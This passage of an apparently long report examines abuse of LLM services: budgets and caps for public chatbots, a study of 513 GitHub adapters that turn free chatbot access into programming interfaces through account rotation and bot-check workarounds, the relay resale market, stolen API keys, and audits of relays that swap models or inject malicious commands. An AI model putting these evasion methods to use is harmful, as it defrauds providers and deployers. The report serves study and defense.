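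A budget must be tied to an identity, which is a problem on a site without logins. The deployer can use a browser cookie or an IP address, but an attacker can replace both. At 3,300 tokens a call, an attacker would need about 124,000 identities to sustain the April attack's peak rate all day. That is a small share of the proxies IPIDEA had, although renting them and keeping them in use would raise *q*. A budget works much better against a single programmer with a coding agent.

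A spending cap applies to the whole application, so an attacker can't get around it by using more identities. If the April peak was exactly ten times normal, ordinary traffic would cost about $1,000 a day. With a daily cap of $2,000, the attack could add no more than $1,000 to a day's bill. But at the peak rate, the chatbot would reach the cap in less than five hours and stop answering everyone for the remaining nineteen. An hourly cap would make each outage shorter but outages more frequent.

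OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommends designing applications so that some functions keep working under heavy load. A documentation chatbot that reaches its cap could switch to a cheaper model or show ordinary search results. It also recommends limits on input size, quotas for each source, timeouts on demanding requests, and monitoring for unusual use. Quotas per source have the same weakness as address limits, since a proxy network gives one attacker thousands of sources. Limits on input size don't depend on identifying the sender, but they also block a developer who pastes in a long error log.

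Monitoring can catch abuse that the limits miss. Willis lists signs such as one user suddenly consuming far more than usual, a surge in refusals from the topic filter, and traffic from an unusual range of accounts or countries. WorkOS adds that abusive traffic can have an abnormally high ratio of output to input tokens, as when someone uses a chatbot to generate stories in bulk.

The ratio can mislead when the abuser is a coding agent. In the Chipotle example, the question about an order has a ratio of about 0.1, and the typed request for a short program stands out with a ratio of about 1. But the agent's eight-round job has a ratio of only 0.04, because the agent resends the earlier rounds each time. An alarm triggered only by high ratios would miss the user who costs the most. Total tokens per visitor would reveal that user, unless the adapter gave each round a new identity.

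### What anonymous customers lose

Most visitors to a documentation page have not signed in, and the controls affect them in different ways.

| Control | What gets past it | Effect on an anonymous customer |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per address | Requests spread over many home connections | Usually none, but people in one office may share an address and its limit |
| Login | Fake accounts | Has to register before asking a single question |
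| Hard puzzle on each request | Models or people that can solve it | Spends about half a minute on each question |
| Invisible bot check | Bots that look human, and people with unrelated requests | Usually notices nothing, but a false alarm means a refusal |
| Token budget per visitor | Many identities | Gets a weaker model or no answer after a long session |
| Spending cap | Nothing, up to the amount of the cap | Loses the chatbot along with everyone else when the money runs out |
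| Alerts on unusual use | Slow abuse that resembles normal traffic | None until staff act on the alert |

Of these, an invisible check is probably the easiest on customers if false alarms are rare. Vercel has not published BotID's false-alarm rate, so a deployer can't tell how many real visitors BotID would block.

The check also blocks some visitors who use software legitimately. According to Sabic's guide, BotID classifies AI assistants and search-engine crawlers as bots unless the site owner makes an exception. Owners can admit assistants from Vercel's directory, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Operator, and add exceptions for others. These exceptions matter for technical documentation because a programmer may well use a coding assistant to ask a question. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft internet standard, proposes a way for a bot to prove that a trusted organization vouches for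 it without revealing its identity. A website could then limit how often a single bot sends requests, but it couldn't use the method to block a particular bot or connect its separate visits.

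## 513 open-source projects that turn free access into programming interfaces

ChipotlAI Max turned Chipotle's chatbot into a programming interface. Other adapters do the same with services such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which offer a free allowance on their own websites and apps. In November 2026, Hou and colleagues at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan published a study of 513 such projects on GitHub. The projects take free inference from 64 services, including Chipotle's chatbot.

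### What counts as freeloading

The study calls this kind of free-riding "LLM service freeloading". A project has to meet three conditions:

1. It gets free inference from a service's website, or from a program that the provider makes for its users. Free plans, trials, promotional credits and anonymous access all count.
2. It offers a programming interface of its own, so that other software can send it requests.
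3. A request to that interface makes the provider run its model through the free channel, and the answer comes back through the interface.

A project counts only if a single path through its code meets all three conditions under the same settings. A project that used free access for its own chat window and a paid key for its programming interface would not count.

The study excludes projects that rely only on paid subscriptions, models running on the user's own machine, or the official interfaces that providers offer to developers. It also excludes repackaging that the provider has authorized and attacks meant only to exhaust a service or run up its bill. The count therefore misses some diversion. For example, ten people who share one paid account through an adapter may be breaking the provider's terms, but the study would not count their software.

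The researchers' definition also requires that a project violate the provider's terms, but their three tests are purely technical. The researchers compared each service's terms with common practices and did not judge each project separately. The figure of 513 therefore counts software that can freeload, whatever its developers intended.

### From 5,181 repositories to 513

Two researchers first examined 100 hand-picked GitHub repositories, each of which stores a project's code and history. They used 30 to settle the labeling rules and labeled the other 70 independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.919, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 100 repositories, 76 qualified, and the code in those 76 supplied patterns for a wider search.

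| Step | Repositories left |
|---|---|
| Run 24 searches on GitHub and remove duplicates | 5,181 |
| Remove tutorials and lists of links | 5,032 |
| Keep those with an interface in the OpenAI, Anthropic or Gemini format | 1,216 |
| Keep those that pass requests to a model and return its answers | 767 |
| Keep those that use free access to a website or client program | 510 |
| Check each one by hand | 507 |
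| Correct errors and add the hand-picked projects | 513 |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, traced the requests through the code of the 1,216 repositories. The researchers then checked the providers' price lists and documentation to confirm that the access was free.

The hand check found three wrong inclusions among the 510. The researchers also examined 100 of the more than 4,500 repositories the searches had rejected and found two that belonged in the study. At that rate, the searches would have missed about 90 projects, though with only 100 checked, the true number could be anywhere from about ten to 300. The total of 513 is therefore probably too low, even before counting projects that are private, on other websites or described in words the searches did not include.

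### Growth, popularity and use

Developers created 477 of the 513 repositories (93.0%) in 2026. The monthly number rose from 41 in July to 78 in August and 91 in September, then fell to 84 in October. The method probably exaggerates the growth somewhat, because a search finds only repositories that are still public, and an adapter from 2024 is not counted if the provider has since ended the free offer.

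A new repository may also contain old code. In 283 projects, some of the commits (saved changes) were older than the repository, and 90 projects shared commits with others. One DeepSeek adapter contained all 48 commits of another, and its owner made only three changes after creating the copy. Many owners soon stop updating their projects. Of 199 repositories that the researchers could follow for three full months after the month of creation, 110 received no further commits. An abandoned adapter is likely to fail once the provider changes its website.

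Most of the projects have attracted almost no attention. On November 16, the median repository had one star, and three quarters had fewer than ten. The ten most popular held 89.0% of all the stars.

The most-starred project, a plugin that uses free models from the coding tool OpenCode, had 75,841 stars about two months after its creation, or roughly 40% of the total. It had one fork (a copy made to change the code) for every 36 stars, while the other nine projects had one for every four to nine. This may be because people have less reason to copy a plugin, but the study does not report checking whether the stars came from real users. Some of the stars for the next two projects, an account manager for Google's coding tool Antigravity and a gateway to many services, may come from people who use them with paid accounts.

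Some users defend free access fiercely. *OpenCode User Hit with Hostile Backlash After Reporting Free AI Loophole* (Gooding, 2026) describes the harassment of someone who had reported a way to use AI through OpenCode for free. The dispute took place in a GitHub thread that has since disappeared.

Hou and colleagues counted software and did not measure traffic, tokens or money lost, so these figures don't show how much inference people took. A project with one star may have served only its developer, while one copy of a popular gateway could serve thousands of people. Some of the routes may no longer work. The study includes Chipotle's chatbot, although Chipotle had reportedly blocked this kind of use by June.

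Even so, the choice of targets indicates that free-riders often want general assistants. The most common sources were the web versions of DeepSeek (105 projects), Gemini (86), Qwen (57) and ChatGPT (37). Just over half of all the projects (264) used at least one of these four.

### A request's route through an adapter

The researchers found 1,588 paths through the projects' code, each leading from a project's programming interface to a service. Grouping paths that differ only in small details leaves 682. The study sorts the work done along these paths into seven groups by function.

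| Group | What the software does | Example, with number of paths |
|---|---|---|
| Handling incoming requests | Accepts a request from the user's program | Checks a key issued by the adapter's operator: 569 |
| Identity and access | Supplies the account or anonymous session that the provider expects | Reuses saved login data: 298 |
| Sessions and workflow | Opens or continues a conversation, as the website would | Creates or closes sessions: 242 |
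| Request adaptation | Rewrites the request in a form the service accepts | Rebuilds the prompt or conversation history: 794 |
| Invocation | Submits the request to the provider | Sends it directly, without a browser: 1,322 |
| Response adaptation | Converts the answer into the format the user's program expects | Converts a streamed answer: 489 |
| Resource management | Chooses accounts and deals with failures | Selects or rotates accounts: 304 |

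Suppose a coding tool requests a change to a program by sending a structured list of the user's instructions, the earlier messages and the tools the model may use, such as one that opens files. A chat website expects one typed message in an ongoing conversation, so the adapter may combine the earlier messages into a single text, open a conversation under an account or anonymous session, and submit the text.

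Many chat websites also have no way to call the coding tool's functions. On 210 paths, the adapter gets around this by turning the model's text into the structured tool requests the program expects. The website usually sends its answer in fragments, which the adapter either passes on as they arrive or collects into one reply.

Direct requests make up 83.2% of the paths. They require few resources from the operator because the adapter imitates the messages the website would send instead of running a browser. Another 228 paths control a browser, and 38 pass the request to the provider's own program on the user's computer. Code for handling access challenges, such as bot checks, appears on 195 paths, but the study does not measure how often it succeeds.

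The separation between incoming requests and the provider's account matters most when the operator serves other people. The operator can issue keys to ten users without sharing the account's login data, and the provider sees one account making all the requests. The users send their prompts through software run by a stranger, who can read them.

One project needs no account because it uses the free access that ChatGPT gives to visitors who have not signed in. It collects the fragments of each answer and returns them in the format of OpenAI's paid interface.

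### One person's allowance and many accounts

Providers that offer each person a free allowance usually enforce it per account. Adapters can exploit this by rotating accounts, switching to another when one account's allowance runs out or for the next request. The study found account selection or rotation on 304 paths (19.1%).

Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, gives free users 50 credits a month. An adapter that draws on 20 Kiro accounts would provide 1,000 credits a month through one interface without any account exceeding its limit. One of the projects the researchers examined closely pools accounts this way for Google's Antigravity, skipping inactive accounts and choosing the first one with allowance left for the requested model. A DeepSeek adapter spreads the work by choosing an account at random for each request and keeping that account for any retries.

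Rotation also makes a free plan cost more than the provider budgeted, because most people probably do not use their full allowance. Suppose 1,000 ordinary users each use 5 of their 50 credits, for a total of 5,000. If 100 pooled accounts each use all 50, they use another 5,000. The pooled accounts double the cost of the free plan, although they are only one in eleven accounts.

An operator needs several accounts to do any of this, and source code does not show how many operators have them. But in April 2026, the maintainer of a DeepSeek adapter complained that operators were registering accounts in bulk and using the project to relay other people's requests.

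### What the providers' terms prohibit

Hou and colleagues could read the terms of 62 of the 64 services. Of these, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of five practices that the projects depend on.

| Practice | Services that ban or limit it, out of 62 |
|---|---|
| Using scripts or unofficial programs to send prompts or extract answers | 57 |
| Passing the service on to other people or applications | 50 |
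| Getting around usage limits or access controls | 49 |
| Letting someone else use an account | 48 |
| Opening extra accounts or claiming free offers repeatedly | 35 |

The figures in the table include partial limits, such as a ban on commercial resale that does not cover free relays. The researchers did not treat a practice as permitted just because the terms did not mention it.

Someone who runs an adapter at home for private use, with one account, neither shares the service nor evades its limits, but would still usually break the rule on automated access. The terms of 12 services do not address redistribution, but 11 of those 12 prohibit another practice in the table, so a free-rider who found a service with no rule against relays would usually still break another rule. As in Chipotle's case, breaking the terms is mainly a matter of contract.

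Rules against opening extra accounts are the least common, although bulk sign-ups depend on such accounts. Providers may rely on their rules against evading limits to cover account rotation, but those rules don't clearly forbid opening several accounts and using each one normally.

Bans can surprise people who did not mean to break the rules. In *Account banned for using opencode, I didn't know*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user who had followed a YouTube video was banned for using OpenCode with Antigravity and asked for access to be restored. Someone replied that others had also complained about bans over third-party tools.

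### How common bulk sign-ups are

Most of the published figures come from Stripe, which processes payments for many AI companies and sells them a fraud detector called Radar. Hou and colleagues cite Stripe's March 2026 estimate that 7.4% of customer sign-ups at AI companies were suspected cases of one person opening several accounts. An interview with Stripe's head of data in Every's *How Stripe is building for an agent native world* gives about 7%.

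Other Stripe figures are higher. The conference talk *How AI changes the fight against fraud* puts the share at 14% of new accounts, and Bakouch's *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* puts it at more than one in six sign-ups. The product page *Abuse prevention* also gives one in six, but describes these as registrations by bad actors "already known to Stripe".

The problem may have grown quickly, but the definitions also differ. A sign-up "linked to" abuse could come from an honest person who shares a device with an abuser. Stripe's growth figures are also hard to reconcile. Lin and Wang reported in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that Radar detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials in February 2026 as in November 2025. In May, Stripe's Emily Sands said such abuse had "more than doubled" in six months, according to Roberts (2026) in *Stripe CEO Patrick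 Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking*.

The share of accounts is a poor guide to the number of people involved. In the same conference talk, Stripe described one user who had opened more than 86,000 accounts at a single AI company. Two such users could account for one sixth of a million sign-ups.

Kilo Code, a coding assistant that launched in 2025 with free credits for new users, noticed bursts of sign-ups from unusual groups of internet addresses. Attackers opened thousands of accounts, then sold them or sent other people's requests through them. The source for this is *Stopping AI and LLM abuse*, a customer story by Stytch, the vendor that supplied the defense.

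Nous Research's free week attracted thousands of fake accounts. According to Vercel, the scripts behind those accounts were generating data in bulk. Nous paid to serve the accounts and also paid the company that handled its logins, which charged for the extra users.

GitHub, which was not advertising a defense, stopped new free trials of Copilot Pro, its coding assistant, on April 10, citing "a significant rise in abuse" (GitHub, 2026). Three days later it also paused existing trials. It did not publish the number of abusers or the cost. In June the company began gradually reopening sign-ups for its paid plans, according to GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026).

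### Identity checks and honest users

Kilo Code required a Google login from the start, but attackers could create or buy Google accounts in bulk. Captchas worked only briefly, probably because each account was worth so much. Lin and Wang estimate that blocking 550,000 risky trials at four AI companies saved $4.4 million in computing, or $8 a trial. A thief who resold that computing at the discount Vercel estimates would get 40 to 80 cents a trial, far more than it costs to get past a captcha.

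Newer checks try to recognize the person behind several accounts. Device fingerprinting combines details of a visitor's browser and computer into a signature that stays recognizable when the email address changes. Stripe's *How to detect fake users and multiaccount sign-up abuse* describes link analysis, which connects accounts that share an email address, device, phone number or billing address. A cluster of accounts that shares several of these probably belongs to one person or group. Once staff confirm that one account is abusive, they can look for others in its cluster. However, a family with one computer or students in a shared laboratory can also form a cluster.

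Requiring a payment card makes each account more expensive to open, but it also puts off honest users. Kilo Code's team thought most developers would refuse to enter card details just to try a new tool, so it used device fingerprints to screen sign-ups and asked for a card only when a sign-up looked suspicious. Stytch reports that many attackers disappeared and that most real users were never asked for a card, but it doesn't give a false alarm rate.

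Cursor, a better-known coding tool, was stricter. At one point it spent about as much on inference for free trials as for some groups of paying customers. It began requiring a card, and product manager Jacob Witt told Stripe's audience that the share of users who became customers fell only slightly. This was not enough, and Cursor later ended its trials. New users could pay $20 a month or use a free plan with only a few requests. Kilo Code and Cursor may both have judged their users correctly, since people are more willing to give card details to a company they already know.

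Card checks can also exclude people for protecting their privacy. Companies have traditionally blocked virtual cards, whose temporary numbers hide the customer's real one, because abusers use them to open repeated trials. Stripe warned in the same talk that legitimate customers use them too. Stripe's product page lists canceling immediately after getting access as a form of trial abuse, although a careful person may do this so they don't forget and get charged.

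Stripe claims 95% precision for its check on free trials, so of every 20 trials it flags, 19 are abusive and one is honest. At $8 each, stopping the 19 saves about $150. If the honest user had a one-in-three chance of subscribing at $20 a month for a year, losing that person would cost $80 in expected revenue. On these figures, the check saves more than it loses. But at the same precision, blocking 550,000 trials would turn away about 27,500 honest people. The calculation also depends on Stripe's own judgment of what counts as abuse.

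A rising conversion rate, the share of trial users who become customers, does not prove that a check is accurate, because blocking honest people who would have tried the product and left raises the rate just as much as blocking abusers. Roberts reports that one Stripe client's rate went from 1 in 25 to 1 in 3 after it began blocking suspicious accounts. If the number of paying customers stayed the same, the client must have blocked 88% of its sign-ups, many times the share of abusers that Stripe estimates across the industry. The startup may have had an unusually severe problem, or it may also have blocked honest people.

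A check at sign-up can also miss bots that a later check catches. At Nous Research, the bot detector accepted several connection signatures as human on the login page, but those signatures were among the most frequently blocked in the chat, where Vercel's software repeated the check.

Identity checks don't stop known customers from exploiting a billing rule. Cursor used to waive the charge for any request that ended in an error, and it counted cancellations as errors. Some users let the coding agent finish nearly all its work, canceled at the last moment and kept the code. Witt said a single request could by then cost as much as $100. When Cursor closed the loophole, its forum filled with complaints, and the company almost reversed the change before concluding that bots had written many of the complaints.

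### Reports to GitHub and the providers

Hou and colleagues reported all 513 projects to GitHub and notified the providers of the 64 services. They sent links to the relevant code and explained how each project exposed free inference. They recommended that providers check a user's right to free access just before the model runs, limit the reuse of login data, and look for accounts that use up their allowances in a coordinated way.

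GitHub had already acted against two of the repositories. Signed-in visitors saw a warning about "malicious content that may cause technical harm", and signed-out visitors could not open the pages. The wording comes from GitHub's rules on malware, so it does not show that GitHub objects to free-riding itself. GitHub also has a direct interest because Copilot is one of the 64 services. As of early December 2026, neither GitHub nor any other provider appears to have responded publicly to the reports.

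## The market that resells diverted access

A programmer who runs an adapter at home takes only as much inference as they can use, but someone who sells the access can take as much as customers will buy. Those customers don't need to know how to build an adapter. The sellers are relays, services that pass customers' requests on to models run by others, usually for much less than the provider charges. The programmer Simon Willison, who wrote about Lenhard's investigation of relays in July 2026, noted that most use free software, either the open-source program one-api or its offshoot new-api. Both programs also have legitimate uses, such as spreading a company's requests across several accounts.

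### Poison Claude

In mid-2026, the login and identity software company Okta examined a relay called Poison Claude, which sold access to four Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Customers paid in cryptocurrency, received a key, and changed their Claude Code settings to send requests to Poison Claude instead of Anthropic.

The operators explained their low prices on their website. At the time, Amazon gave new cloud customers $100 in credits and another $100 for completing certain activities. Customers could spend the credits on Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. Poison Claude pooled accounts that held these credits, sent each request through one of them, and charged 5 to 15% of the official price. Okta thinks the accounts probably came from fraudulent sign-ups.

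Amazon pays for the computing. At those prices, a $100 credit brings in $5 to $15, so the operators profit as long as each account costs them less than that.

The operators also left a status page open to the public, which listed 881 users, 872 of them active. Few services have 99% of their accounts in use, so "active" may mean only that the operators had not closed the account. The page did not show how many tokens people used. If each active user consumed $200 worth of tokens a month at official prices, the operators would take in $8,700 to $26,000 a month but would need about 1,740 new $100 credits each month.

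Okta also examined Ecomagent, a relay that attributed its discounts to credits for startups. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 in credits, equal to 3,500 of Amazon's $100 credits, and larger credits would make this kind of resale easier. A sample answer in Ecomagent's documentation carried an identifier typical of Google's cloud, but the answers Okta received in its own test did not, so it is unclear where Ecomagent was getting its tokens at the time of the test.

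### Where the cheap tokens come from

Lenhard based his June 2026 account mainly on a Chinese-language forum where relay operators discussed their methods. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, relied on informal conversations and public posts. Together with the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, they describe these sources:

| Source | What the relay does | Who bears the cost |
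|---|---|---|
| Free trials and credits | Opens or buys many accounts and pools them | The provider or cloud company |
| Shared subscriptions | Divides one $200-a-month plan among several customers | The provider, which priced the plan for one person |
| Chargebacks | Pays by card, uses the tokens, then disputes the charge | The provider |
| Stolen cards | Buys accounts with someone else's card | The cardholder, or the provider after a refund |
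| Open support chatbots | Sends customers' requests through a business's chatbot | The deployer |
| Stolen keys | Uses another customer's access to a model | The account holder |

Nobody has measured how much of the resold access comes from each source. Support chatbots are probably a minor source for relays that sell the strongest models, because a relay cannot honestly sell access to a chatbot running on Haiku as Opus. They are still worth finding for relays that sell cheaper models or mislabel what they sell.

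Most participants handle only one or two steps of the business. Qian describes merchants who open accounts in bulk, services that supply foreign phone numbers for sign-up checks, and people who study providers' software to learn how it detects abuse. A relay buys from these suppliers and sells to developers, companies and smaller resellers. When a provider shuts down a relay's accounts, the suppliers can sell to another relay.

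### Why people buy

The most obvious reason is price. Lenhard found $3,333 of Anthropic credit on sale for 425 yuan, about $60, which is less than 2% of face value. He converts this to 13 cents of usage per dollar spent, but 0.13 is the number of yuan a buyer pays per dollar of credit.

Many buyers also have no official access. Anthropic and OpenAI do not serve mainland China, and signing up with Anthropic takes a foreign phone number and a foreign payment card. A Chinese customer can use a relay without either and pay through WeChat or Alipay. Qian describes the customers as professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists.

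Others buy access to collect training data for distillation, which requires training a model on a very large number of answers from a stronger one. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that one proxy network behind such a campaign had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Qian objects that this makes relays sound like a tool of a few Chinese laboratories, when most of their customers only want a better coding assistant.

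The relay's operator can also collect data, because every prompt and answer passes through the relay's servers. Some Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit comes from selling these logs and that the cheap tokens are only there to attract customers. Qian could not verify this, though collections of Claude's answers with no clear origin do circulate on Hugging Face. But Poison Claude's prices show that an operator with cheap enough accounts can charge 5 to 15% of list price without selling logs.

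Estimates of the market's size count website visits or sellers, not tokens or money. The ten busiest relays that Lenhard tracks together receive 3.6 million website visits a month, though one customer may visit many times, and programs that send requests may never open the website. He also found price-comparison sites, affiliate programs and a directory that holds a daily lottery for access keys. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

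The security company Team Cymru published a count of relay servers in September 2026. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives 80,000 in its headline but over 10,800 in its summary. *Team Cymru unmasks shady Chinese proxy network* (Cimpanu, 2026) gives 10,000, so the lower figure is more likely to be the number of relays. This number doesn't measure how many operators or customers there are, because one operator can run many servers and a server can have many customers or none.

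### Stolen keys

Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term LLMjacking in 2024 for illegally accessing a language model, most often with stolen credentials. The account holder is billed for the attacker's use. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) estimated that this could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day with Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most expensive model. In one three-hour period that July, attackers sent 61,000 requests through Amazon Bedrock. About 95% of the prompts Sysdig examined were for role-playing. A student in Russia, where Amazon had restricted its services, used the stolen access for a university project on chatbots.

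Unit 42 responded to recent incidents in which attackers had put exposed keys into a relay within minutes and run up nearly $1 million in charges before the victim stopped them. Kirk (2026) of Okta describes what is probably the same bill in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, and also reports that a software architect received a $25,000 bill in April. These are among the worst cases and do not show what a typical victim loses.

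Thieves get keys from code that developers have carelessly published, from phishing, and from malware that copies login data out of browsers. Kirk's team analyzed a collection of such data released on Telegram in August 2026. It came from 5,871 infected computers and included thousands of working login sessions for technology and AI companies, but only dozens of working access keys. Unit 42 also warns of malicious software packages that steal credentials from developers who install them and then spread through the developers' own code.

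A stolen key is more useful to a relay than a support chatbot. The attacker can choose any model the account allows, without a system prompt or topic filter. Sysdig saw attackers enable models that their victims had never used and turn off the logs that would have recorded the prompts. Companies usually pay after use, and many accounts have no spending limit. But the owner can cancel a stolen key without affecting customers, while a public chatbot has to stay open to strangers. The legal position is also clearer, because a person who uses someone else's key has taken over an identity. A lawyer's comparison of Chipotle's chatbot to free cheese samples therefore does not apply.

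Models left unprotected on the internet fall between these cases, because attackers need no key to use them. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign that searched for such systems and resold access to them. Pillar Security's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Because the targets were decoys, the figure measures how actively attackers searched rather than how much they stole.

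### What the buyer gets

A relay's customer cannot see which model answered. Customers who buy directly from a provider also have to trust it, but the provider has a reputation to protect and a contract with them. Two audits tested whether relays deliver what they sell. Neither established where the relays got their access, and some of the relays charged the official price or more, so the results do not apply only to sellers of diverted access.

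Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, searched the code behind academic papers and found 17 relays that 187 papers had used. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of them. The researchers tested eight models on each of three popular relays, using a fingerprinting program that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. In 11 of the 24 tests, the closest match was not the advertised model.

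Six of the 11 mismatches pointed to a weaker model. At two relays, for example, answers sold as GPT-5 resembled those of GLM-4 9B, a small free model. The other five pointed to a close relative of the advertised model, including GPT-5 in place of the cheaper GPT-5 mini. A relay has little reason to give customers a more expensive model, so some of the mismatches may be errors. In a trial with known models, the program wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. The two relays whose GPT-5 resembled GLM-4 scored within 8 percentage points of the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics, which a model that small could hardly do.

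A correct fingerprint did not guarantee good answers either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three relays, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% when the researchers bought it from Google. They suspect the relays turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. Price did not indicate quality, as one relay charged the full official price for its supposed GPT-5.

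In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and cheaper models usually missed. They asked each question five times through the relay and through the official service, and repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. The relay's answers differed measurably from the official ones for at least one model at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and at two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a gap this large between the two groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

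The table shows some of the largest drops in accuracy from the official service to the relay, in percentage points. The researchers did not name the relays.

| Relay | Price | Model | Shortfall in the first test | Shortfall in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R20 | Below official | Claude Opus 5 | 59 | 58 |
| R11 | Below official | Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 28 |
| R01 | Below official | Claude Opus 5 | 29 | 26 |
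| R17 | Below official | GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 3 |
| R10 | Same as official | Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 20 |
| R02 | Same as official | GPT-6 Astra | −2 | 25 |

A customer who tested R02 once and trusted it afterward would have been wrong within three weeks. The shortfalls do not prove that a relay swapped models, because added instructions or different settings can also lower accuracy. A relay that swaps models can also score well. When the researchers simulated a relay that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, their test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

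Some relays also reported more input tokens than the customer had sent. For one question, the official service counted 36 input tokens and three relays counted about 4,400. Across five relays, the excess ranged from 4,200 to 60,000 tokens per request. The relays may have added long instructions of their own or inflated the count. One relay, R11, charged for the extra tokens, and the researchers could not check the bills of the other four. An extra 4,000 tokens add little to the bill for a coding agent that sends 100,000 at a time, but they can cancel much of the discount on short questions.

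Wu and colleagues checked 3,332 answers to harmless programming requests for malicious additions and confirmed none. But they included only relays that had English websites and accepted credit cards or PayPal, so a relay like Poison Claude would not have qualified. They also gave the relays no passwords or keys to steal. In an April 2026 study described in Risky Business' *Malicious LLM proxy routers found in the wild*, nine relays inserted malicious commands into answers, 17 used access keys that the researchers had left as bait, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet.

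### What providers do about it

Anthropic has the strictest controls of the large providers, according to Qian. In September 2025 it barred companies majority-owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government ID and a live selfie. It also built a system to detect abusive accounts in Asian time zones, which it planned to remove because it had developed other detection methods. OpenAI warns that customers who resell access in unsupported countries may lose their accounts.

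Banning an account removes one source of tokens. The provider sees the relay's address and accounts but not the people behind the requests. Qian estimates that a banned operator can set up a new relay within hours.

Identity checks raise the cost of each account, which hurts some suppliers more than others. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass such checks, and that iris scans for another identity scheme sold for under $30. If a verified account cost an operator $20, collecting Anthropic's $5 trial credits would no longer be profitable, because each credit brings in 50 cents when resold at a tenth of its value. Reselling a $100 Amazon credit at Poison Claude's prices would also lose money. A startup grant worth tens of thousands of dollars would still be profitable, and a $200 subscription shared by several customers might be. Anthropic's checks also cover only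 its own accounts, and Poison Claude used Amazon accounts.

Amazon releases the second $100 only after certain activity, but this rule had not stopped Poison Claude by July. Okta recommends that providers require passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a device. It has not yet seen passkeys used in any campaign of fake sign-ups. However, Okta sells passkey logins, and people whom operators pay to open accounts can create passkeys too.

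Okta also reported Poison Claude to Anthropic and Cloudflare, whose network hid the location of the relay's server. Cloudflare put a phishing warning on the main website, but by July 16 it had declined to act against the second address, which handled customers' requests. Okta did not say whether the relay lost customers.

Unit 42 and Kirk recommend spending limits, alerts on unusual use, and rules that accept a key only from the company's own internet addresses to limit the misuse of stolen keys. A key that expires within hours gives a thief less time to use it. These measures depend mostly on the account holder. Willison wants providers to offer strict caps that shut an application off once its spending reaches a set amount, because anyone who finds an unprotected application can now profit from it in the relay market. Unit 42 found that victims have little chance of getting their money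 back.

Lawsuits have mostly concerned stolen keys. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using customers' stolen keys to sell access to OpenAI's models on its cloud, and a court let it seize a website the group depended on. There seems to be no public record of a provider suing a relay that only pooled free credits. Feldman argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that selling Chinese customers access to leading American models is illegal and that the US government already has the means to pursue the sellers. In China, relays break the rules on registering AI services, but according to Qian, small ones usually go unpunished. Sellers can avoid banks and card companies by taking cryptocurrency, which Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) identifies as a support for this market.

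No provider appears to have published figures on whether its measures have reduced resale. Four of the 17 relays that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they finished their paper, but they did not know why. Prices are an indirect indicator, because a shortage of accounts should make relays more expensive. Qian described prices of about 10% of the official rate in the spring of 2026, and the cheapest relays in Lenhard's June ranking charged 2 to 6%. These prices are only weak evidence that the bans had not made accounts scarce, because the two samples differ and relays can also cut prices by substituting cheaper models. Lenhard expects stricter identity checks to push abusers toward the applications that businesses build on these models, where anyone can still ask questions without showing identification.
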